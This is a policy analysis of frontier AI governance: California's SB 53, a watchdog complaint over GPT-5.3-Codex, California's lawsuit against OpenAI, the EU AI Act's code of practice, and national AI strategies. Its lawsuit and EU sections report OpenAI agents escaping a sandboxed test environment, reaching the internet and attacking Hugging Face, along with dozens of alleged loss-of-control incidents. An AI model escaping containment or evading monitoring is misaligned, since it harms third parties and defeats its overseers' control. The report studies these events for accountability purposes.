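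Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and wrote that it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy and explained why at length. The law would have allowed this change even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, because a company may weaken that document too if it publishes its reasons.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

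The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework, and therefore the law. OpenAI had not yet published its separate legal framework.

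The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about whether OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned models. The Midas Project thought it required them for any model with High cyber capability. In its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only for a model that could also work independently over long periods. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. Calvin replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

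OpenAI's interpretation mattered because the company did not claim to have the safeguards. It was monitoring the model's internal use only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not adequately protect against the risks of internal deployment.

OpenAI's evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy was mixed. The company had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage cyber operations, which supports OpenAI's claim. But US government testers saw it make new findings after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that other results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Without a robust test, OpenAI was in a weak position to rely on the model lacking this ability, particularly when the published rule didn't clearly make the ability a condition.

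OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". OpenAI had promised to clarify the wording in future versions, but apparently had not done so when its models broke out of a test environment in July.

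This case also shows that a company can dispute an accusation even when the wording of its framework seems clear. Critics thought the sentence at issue had only one meaning, but OpenAI relied on a second reading. No independent body could decide between the readings before the release, and afterwards only the Attorney General could take the dispute to court under SB 53.

### What the law has changed so far

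SB 53 has clearly caused companies to publish documents. OpenAI and Anthropic say they wrote their new frameworks to comply with it, and xAI adopted its definition of catastrophe just before the law took effect. Companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but the Future of Life Institute judged that these had "weak teeth".

There is less evidence that the law has changed how companies build or test models. Anthropic described the law's requirements as practices that responsible developers already followed, and it had published reports with its new models for years. For such a company, the law mostly prevents it from becoming less transparent. Developers that used to publish their safety reports late, or not at all, have more to change.

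The public doesn't yet know how many critical incidents companies have reported. Companies send the reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to them. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary without company names. A low number could mean that few serious incidents occurred, that most serious incidents fell outside the law's definition, or that companies failed to report them.

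The law's supporters and critics disagree about how well the state can verify compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

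The statute supports the critics on this point. It requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit or give the state a right to inspect models, so the state relies on what companies send and what employees choose to disclose. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also lists basic decisions that remain open, including how detailed frameworks should be. Several contributors have since moved to organizations with an interest in those decisions: one writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and one adviser at OpenAI.

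That adviser, Dean Ball, has made the best-known case for leaving the content to companies. As Model Republic summarises it, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. This is a good argument against writing a particular virology test into law, but a poor one against audits, which could check whether a company kept its promises without deciding what they should be.

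| Element | SB 53 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Stated for which companies must comply; partly stated for danger, because companies choose the capability thresholds | Partly stated: three tiers, with words such as "many" undefined |
| Evaluation | Partly stated: companies must assess risk, by methods they choose | Partly stated: tests and a "holistic judgment" |
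| Trigger | Partly stated: releases and incidents require reports, but no level of risk requires a company to stop | Partly stated: no release if risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
| Outside check | Partly stated: reports to the state and protected whistleblowers, but no audits | Partly stated: optional outside experts |
| Enforcement | Stated: the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation | Stated, through SB 53 |

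### The lawsuit of November 2026

When California sued an AI company over safety, it relied on laws much older and more general than its frontier AI law. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law on its opening page. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

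Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had removed protections from them and failed to monitor them properly. He says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

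According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Even if those figures are right, the gap would not in itself violate SB 53, which requires companies to report only critical incidents, and to the state rather than the public. But it could help Bonta argue that OpenAI's public statements were misleading.

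SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for this case. Its definition of a critical incident may not cover an attack that injured nobody, and OpenAI's legal framework covers internally used models only in some circumstances. Outside its whistleblower section, SB 53 provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. SB 53 expressly leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so he didn't have to rely on it.

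### How a loose assurance becomes enforceable

The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that a company misled the public, the state must prove that the company's statements were likely to deceive a reasonable person. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone, that a particular customer relied on the statements, or that the company crossed a numerical threshold in a safety framework.

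This makes general law useful against assurances that would score poorly on the five elements of a testable commitment. "We test our models in secure, monitored environments" has no threshold or trigger, but it makes a factual claim that could mislead people if the environments were insecure and unmonitored. Courts are more lenient about boasts too vague for anyone to rely on, such as "we care deeply about safety". The vaguest language is therefore still the safest for a company, but a company that wants to reassure customers usually has to be more specific.

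A sentence in OpenAI's legal framework shows how difficult this could be to prove. In a passage about insider threats, OpenAI wrote in May that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited outgoing connections. Less than two months later, its models reached the internet and attacked another company. A prosecutor could argue that readers would have taken the sentence to mean this couldn't easily happen. OpenAI could answer that the restrictions existed but the models got past them. The case would depend on what OpenAI knew about the weaknesses when it published the sentence, and whether leaving them out gave a false impression.

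For the nuisance claim, Bonta must show that OpenAI's conduct interfered substantially and unreasonably with a right that the public shares. He doesn't need to show that OpenAI broke a promise or made a misleading statement. The California Attorney General's office argues in its press release on the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". OpenAI could reply that an attack on one company doesn't injure the public at large, or that its new safeguards have removed the danger. The 80 alleged incidents matter to this claim because they suggest a continuing risk to anyone with a computer on the internet.

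Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law from each defendant, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would cost as much as SB 53's $1 million fine. The total fine depends on how a court counts violations. It might treat one misleading web page as a single violation, or count one for each customer who read it.

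OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published since July, and said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office. The first argument may help OpenAI show that it behaved no less reasonably than its competitors. It is a weaker answer to the claim about misleading statements, because other companies' problems don't make OpenAI's assurances true. The new safeguards could reduce the need for a court order but wouldn't cancel penalties for OpenAI's earlier conduct.

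If Bonta won, companies would have reason to check that their safety claims were accurate, but also to make fewer of them. SB 53 limits how far they can cut back because it requires large developers to keep publishing frameworks and reports. The two laws could therefore work better together than separately, because these developers would have to publish safety information and could be penalised under the Unfair Competition Law if it was misleading.

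### New York and Illinois

Two other states have followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Companies still decide most of what their frameworks contain, so the higher penalty may give them more reason to write vague ones.

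Illinois has gone further than California on outside checks. Its legislature voted unanimously on 27 May 2026 to require audits of frontier AI developers, the day before OpenAI published its legal framework, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Published Its AI Governance Framework Before the Laws Required It*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, sees value in states trying different approaches but warns that small disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation. Federal law could also end these state efforts. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing a federal duty to publish safety frameworks, and SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it.

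Audits would fill the largest gap in California's law, but they wouldn't remove developers' incentive to promise little. Model Republic says an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is so easy to follow.

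## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to test a model itself and to order a company to take the model off the market. California's frontier AI law provides neither power. The Commission acts as regulator through its AI Office. The Act became law in 2024 and covers many uses of AI, with special duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are the most advanced models, whose misuse or failure could do harm on a large scale. The Act states these duties briefly and in general terms, so a voluntary code of practice sets out how a company can meet them.

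### The 10²⁵ line

The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the EU sets no minimum revenue for developers. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, still has this number, though the Commission can change it as technology improves.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing-power threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the Act, tells companies to estimate how much computing power they will use before the main training run starts. The AI Office should therefore learn of many models before their training is finished.

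For a standard language model that uses all its parameters (the learned numbers) on every token of text, the guidelines give an approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 90% of the 10²⁵ threshold, so the company doesn't have to notify anyone yet. If it then decides to use another 2 × 10²⁴ operations for reinforcement learning and generating private training text, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the two-week notification period begins.

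The guidelines allow estimates to be off by 30% either way. If a model's estimate is 9 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, so two honest teams could put the same model on different sides of the EU's threshold. This can happen only when the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵. Any model above California's threshold is well outside that range, at no less than ten times the EU's threshold.

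A company can also calculate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At half their peak speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

The exclusions from the count matter more than the error margin. A company must include the computing power it used to generate private training text, even text it discarded. But if a small model learned from a larger one, the company may omit the operations that trained the larger model. The count could therefore understate the small model's capability. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative.

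A company whose model is above the threshold can seek an exemption from the duties by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards have removed the danger, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties.

### Four duties, and models that nobody releases

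The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page lists four duties for developers of these models:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on

It is unclear how far these duties cover a model that a company never plans to release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, argues that this exclusion could apply to models like the unreleased one mainly responsible for OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face.

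The Commission has a good answer for models that a company intends to sell, because its guidelines count a model's life from the main training run and the Act's duty to mitigate risks includes risks from development. Its answer is weaker for a pure research model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the break-in, and the exclusion wouldn't help OpenAI with that model if it was already on the European market.

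### Measurable tiers, chosen levels

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code, which was published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

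For each one, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The company also has to estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next tier. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, after allowing for a safety margin.

| Subject | What the chapter fixes | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | They must be measurable and based on capability | The tests and the levels |
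| Risk estimates | They must cover the probability and severity of harm | Figures, or words such as "unlikely" |
| Safety margin | It must allow for weak testing, later improvements and safeguards that fail | Its size |
| Going ahead | Only if the risk is acceptable | What counts as acceptable |
| Security | It must address attackers comparable to ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million | Which stronger attackers to defend against |
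| Outside evaluators | They must be independent and have enough access and time | Who they are |

Two companies could follow the code and accept very different levels of risk. One might set its top cyber tier at a model that completes three of ten simulated attacks on company networks, and treat a model that completes two as having reached it, to leave a margin. Another might set the tier at eight and treat seven as reaching it. Both tiers are measurable, and the AI Office could question the second company's justification, but the code gives no number for judging whether eight is too high.

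According to the think tank CSET, the main benefit is that companies must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, which stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This is an improvement, although a company can still revise its framework. If it does, it must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office the full text within five business days. It must also have a framework in place at least two weeks before a model goes on the market.

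Unlike most company policies, the code calls for an estimate of the probability of harm. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies typically compare test results with capability thresholds and don't estimate the risk itself. But the code accepts an estimate in words, and "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

The rule on going ahead is firmer, since signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they find its risks acceptable. Anthropic, which has signed the code, dropped a similar promise to pause from its own policy in February 2026. Unlike Anthropic's old policy, the chapter has no exception for a company with careless rivals. But each company defines "acceptable" for itself, so it could try to include its rivals' behaviour in the definition, and the AI Office would have to decide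 whether to object.

### Independent evaluators

Signatories must have outside experts evaluate a model before its release, unless the model is no more dangerous than one the company has already shown to be safe, or the company looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The code suggests an open call lasting 20 business days as one way to search. A company that can't find evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

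The White House accord of 2026 left "independent" undefined, but the code defines it. An evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and be free to reach its own conclusions. The definition doesn't specify how large a fee creates dependence, which could be a problem for a small evaluator with one big client.

After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The company can't normally delay publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days. SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks, and none of those companies had promised evaluators this freedom to publish.

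### Reports that the public can't read

By the time a company releases a model, it must send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each. For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them. The AI Office may let a company acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late if the company sends a shorter one at once.

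The AI Office receives these reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The company must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, and the code sets no date for publication. If Google again released a model weeks before its public safety report, the AI Office might already have the evidence that outside critics lacked.

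Outsiders therefore can't check most of what the code requires. They can see that a summary exists, but not whether the full report contains a sound argument, how large the safety margin was, or whether the AI Office asked for changes.

The same is true of incident reports, which have the code's most exact deadlines. A signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Unlike California's law, the code clearly covers a serious cyberattack that injures nobody.

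The July break-in was an early test of the five-day rule, since OpenAI had signed the code. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. If he is right, OpenAI may have missed the deadline, published the post before the five days were up, or thought the rule didn't apply to a research model. The public can't tell which, because incident reports under the code are confidential.

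### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Soares (2026) gives this list in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, but calls Musk's company X rather than xAI.

The Act binds all of them, whether or not they signed. The difference is in how they show that they comply:

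- **A full signatory** can point to the code. The Commission will concentrate on whether the company follows it, and may reduce a fine if it does.
- **xAI** has this advantage for safety and security only. It must find another way to show that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.
- **Meta** must show that its own methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the code step by step. The Commission warns that companies in this position may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

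Signing the code does not prove that a company complies with the Act, according to the code's own text. A company could also break the code and still comply with the Act if it met the same duty another way.

### Fines and the start of enforcement

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make the models they released before August 2025 comply.

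A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the amendments were under negotiation that the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that those powers began on schedule.

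The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the grounds for a fine, which include breaking the Act's rules, giving the Commission misleading information and refusing it access to a model. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

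The Act also gives companies less reason to write vague frameworks than California's law does, because the AI Office can examine whether the promised safeguards are adequate as well as whether the company followed them.

| Element | AI Act | Safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Stated for which models it covers; absent for the level of danger | Partly stated: measurable tiers, but each company sets the level |
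| Evaluation | Partly stated: "state of the art" tests | Partly stated: detailed standards for testing, but companies choose the tests |
| Trigger | Partly stated: companies must mitigate risks | Stated: a company proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable |
| Outside check | Stated: the AI Office can demand documents and test models | Partly stated: independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
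| Enforcement | Stated: fines, restrictions and recalls | Stated, through the Act |

### What the AI Office has done

For the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses companies' risk assessments with them. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers when they are not enough.

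The AI Office used one of those powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their four duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, particularly at companies that had skipped the voluntary talks or published no summary of their training data.

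The Commission did not publish a full list of recipients, and the Act keeps their answers confidential. Outsiders therefore know that the AI Office asked questions, but not whether the answers satisfied it.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Linking a recall to specific incidents made the threat more credible, but the Commission has to be willing and able to carry it out.

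Staffing is one limit. Soares reports that in July the AI Office had 145 employees, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. That is about one compliance worker for each company that received a request. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. It also has an advisory panel of 60 independent scientists and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help its small staff find the worst problems.

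Politics may also limit enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which joined other groups in urging the Commission to use its new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

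### Changes to company frameworks

So far, the code has most clearly affected what companies write. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework matches the code in its risk tiers, its test of "acceptable" risk, its section on harmful manipulation and its six-month reviews, and xAI's framework of June 2026 borrows the code's wording. So much overlap is hard to explain without the code. Companies that want to do the same can start from METR's (2025) template, which is based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter.

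But the revised frameworks are not always easier to test. The code requires measurable tiers, yet since it appeared, xAI has dropped its numerical limits and Google DeepMind has dropped its example of a doubling. The AI Office is entitled to the complete frameworks, so the companies may have given it more precise versions, but outsiders can't compare those with the published ones.

The code applies its rule on acceptable risk to development as well as release, but OpenAI's legal framework has no explicit duty to stop developing a dangerous model. The AI Office could ask OpenAI to add one. If OpenAI then did so, that would be good evidence that the code had strengthened a commitment and not just influenced its wording.

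It is much harder to show that the code has changed how companies test or release models. For example, OpenAI's main explanations for its pauses in 2026 did not depend on European law.

### Cost and uncertainty

Industry groups objected from the start that the code would be expensive and unclear. The trade association ACT (2024) responded to the first draft by asking for templates and clearer limits on what small companies would have to do. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

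The final chapter addresses some of the concerns about small companies. These companies may put less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office to help them find evaluators. Any company can also skip some of the work for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one. Few small companies train models using more than 10²⁵ operations anyway.

The Commission says its documents reduce uncertainty. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the guidelines gave companies "legal certainty" about their duties, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. This is convincing about procedure. The Act requires companies to report incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets a number of days. Similarly, the guidelines give a formula and an error margin for computing power.

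The reply is less convincing about how much safety work is enough. Signatories must use "state of the art" evaluations, which the code defines as going beyond accepted best practice, so the standard will rise as the field improves. A company can't easily budget for that, or know in advance what level of risk the AI Office will tolerate. Meta refused to sign but still faces this problem, because it must meet the same four duties for any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU, and must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

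## National AI strategies

A national AI strategy mainly commits the government that publishes it. The EU's AI Act sets fines for companies, but nobody can fine a government for missing its own targets. Parliaments, journalists and voters can hold it to account only if they can tell whether it has done what it promised.

Four governments published or updated such strategies in 2025:

- **United States.** The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out in July. The law firm Katten counted more than 90 federal actions, which the administration intended to take "in the coming weeks and months".
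- **United Kingdom.** The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) contains 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. The government agreed with 47 of them at once, according to Wiggin's *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*.
- **China.** In August, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its "AI Plus" policy for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation.
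- **European Union.** The European Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan in April, mostly about computing power and investment, and the Apply AI Strategy in October, about adoption. Both build on the EU's older Digital Decade targets for 2030.

### Eight economic goals and eight safety goals

The first table takes two goals on adoption or computing power from each government.

| Government | Economic goal | Number | Date | Responsible body | Public progress reports |
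|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Give federal staff access to leading language models | No: everyone who could benefit, where practicable | No | Each federal agency | None promised |
| US | Speed up permits for data centres | No | No | Several agencies | None promised |
| UK | Expand public AI computing power | 20 times | 2030 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Yes |
| UK | Adopt AI faster than any other G7 country | No | No | The same department | Yes, but with no measure of adoption |
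| China | Spread AI devices, agents and similar applications | Over 70%, then over 90% | 2027, then 2030 | National Development and Reform Commission, as coordinator | None promised |
| China | Coordinate computing power across the country | No | No | The same commission | None promised |
| EU | Get businesses to use cloud computing, big data or AI | 75% | 2030 | European Commission and member states | Yearly |
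| EU | Expand data centres | At least 3 times | Within five to seven years | European Commission | General updates |

The second table does the same for safety.

| Government | Safety goal | Number | Date | Responsible body | Public progress reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Fund research on understanding and controlling AI models | No | No | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | None promised |
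| US | Bring agencies and researchers together to share lessons on testing AI | At least two meetings a year | Every year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None promised |
| UK | Keep supporting and expanding the AI Security Institute | No | No | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Yes |
| UK | Build a market for independent checks on AI products | No | No | The same department | Yes |
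| China | Set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI risks | No | No | National Development and Reform Commission, as coordinator | None promised |
| China | Prevent harm from opaque models, false answers and biased algorithms | No | No | The same commission | None promised |
| EU | Open a help desk for companies that must follow the AI Act | One desk | 2025 | The Commission's AI Office | The opening was public |
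| EU | Publish guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk | One set | February 2026 | European Commission | Publication would be public |

Four of the eight economic goals set a target level and a deadline, but none of the safety goals do. The closest are the American meetings and the two European items, which are process commitments. Counting the American meetings as a measurable target would bring the safety total to one.

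This is weak evidence that economic goals are more often measurable. If the five measurable goals were chosen at random from the sixteen, at least four would be economic about one time in seven. Someone else could also reasonably pick different goals from documents this long.

A more convincing difference is that the economic targets measure results the government wants, such as more computing power or more businesses using AI, while the nearest safety equivalents measure activity. For example, CAISI could hold two meetings every year without anyone learning how to detect a dangerous model.

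The United States is the main exception. Its two economic goals have neither a number nor a date, while the safety meetings have both. The plan also includes an unusually firm safety measure that is not in the table. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would create a way to enforce this rather than rely on suppliers' word. An inspector could check compliance for each purchase.

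The DNA rule also weakens the usual excuse for vague safety goals, which is that nobody knows how to measure safety. A government cannot set a target for "risk from AI" the way it can for computing power, but it could promise to test a stated share of the most capable models before their release, or to publish its findings within a stated number of days. These would still be process commitments, but they would address the danger much more directly than a commitment to hold a meeting.

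The EU's strategies contain little on safety, partly because the AI Act already has binding duties. The Act also set a February 2026 deadline for the high-risk guidelines, so companies and critics could see on the day that the Commission had missed it. Nobody could tell whether China's emergency response system was late or incomplete, because the State Council set no deadline for it and did not describe what a finished system would include.

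### What counts as adoption

China's State Council doesn't specify what its AI adoption target is a percentage of, though the target looks like the most exact goal in either table. It wants the "penetration rate" of new intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The rate could be a percentage of people, households, businesses or devices, and a phone with a built-in assistant that its owner never opens might count.

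How hard the target is to meet depends heavily on how the rate is measured. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 36.5% of the population. By that measure, China had to nearly double its rate in two and a half years. If the rate is the share of new phones with some AI feature, manufacturers could get most of the way to the target by updating their software.

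Measuring AI adoption by businesses has the same problem. Suppose a country has 1,000 companies. In 700, at least one employee has tried a chatbot at work. In 300, employees use AI every week, and 60 have rebuilt an important part of their operations around it. A minister could truthfully announce an adoption rate of 70%, 30% or 6%. If the 60 companies are very large, they might employ a quarter of the country's workers, so the minister could also announce a rate of 25%, measured by share of employment.

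The EU clearly defines business use of AI, but its adoption target combines AI with other technologies. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys businesses with at least ten employees and asks whether they use any of several listed AI technologies. By this measure, 13.5% used AI in 2024 and about 20% in 2025. The 2030 target is for 75% of businesses to take up cloud computing, big data *or* AI. Read literally, this target could be met without any business using AI, if enough of them used cloud computing. The Commission's yearly reports give a separate figure for AI, so readers can still track its adoption.

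Britain's ambition is to be "the fastest adopting AI country in the G7". This has a clear comparison group but no measure of adoption, and "fastest" is ambiguous. If adoption rises in a year from 5% to 15% in one country and from 40% to 60% in another, both could claim to be the fastest, the first because its rate tripled and the second because it gained twice as many percentage points.

A narrower target is easier to test. The British government reports that hospitals now use AI on a third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. It is clear whether an X-ray has gone through the software, and hospitals record the total. The figure doesn't measure whether diagnoses improved, which would require comparing results with and without the software.

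### Britain's account of its 50 recommendations

Britain has published the most detailed account of its own progress. In January 2026 the government issued a one-year update, also called *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), and reported that it had met 38 of the 50 actions. It also opened a public dashboard with an entry for each action.

The government assessed its own progress. According to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, the data science team in the prime minister's office built the dashboard. Every action counts equally, so launching a scholarship adds as much to the score as a huge expansion of computing power.

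Progress was slower on regulation, where the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that the government had met only half of the recommendations. This fits the pattern in the tables, but the comparison with safety is imperfect because several of the regulation recommendations were meant to help companies. One unfinished item was a "sandbox" for testing AI products that existing rules hold back.

Some of the progress consists of announcements. The government counts £28.2 billion of investment from five "AI Growth Zones", areas with faster planning and easier access to electricity for data centres, but lists "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" among the work still to do. A separate government infographic, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), gives £68 billion of investment "pledged" since January 2025. Companies can withdraw pledges, so neither figure measures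 how many data centres have been built.

The government's skills target is to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030, but it reports progress by counting courses rather than workers. It says that it and its industry partners have delivered over a million courses. If each person took four, a million courses would have reached 250,000 people, and the total doesn't show how many finished or learned anything.

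The computing target is much easier to test, because anyone who knows which machines the government has switched on can work out whether it is on course. Public AI computing capacity rose from 2 exaflops in 2024 to 21 in 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), and the government is aiming for 420 by 2030, 20 times the 2025 figure. A twentyfold increase on 2024 would have been only 40 exaflops, so on these figures the government chose the far more demanding baseline. Meeting the target requires capacity to grow by about 82% a year for five years.

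### Whether the work was already planned

Much of what the government reported in January 2026 began before the plan existed.

| Reported achievement | What existed before January 2025 | What the plan could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that opened in July 2025 | The previous government announced its funding in 2023 | Probably little |
| AI on a third of chest X-rays | The previous government set up the fund that paid for it in 2023 | Perhaps the speed of the rollout |
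| The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Ministers had introduced the bill in October 2024 | Probably little |
| £240 million for the AI Security Institute | The institute had existed since 2023 | The size of the budget |
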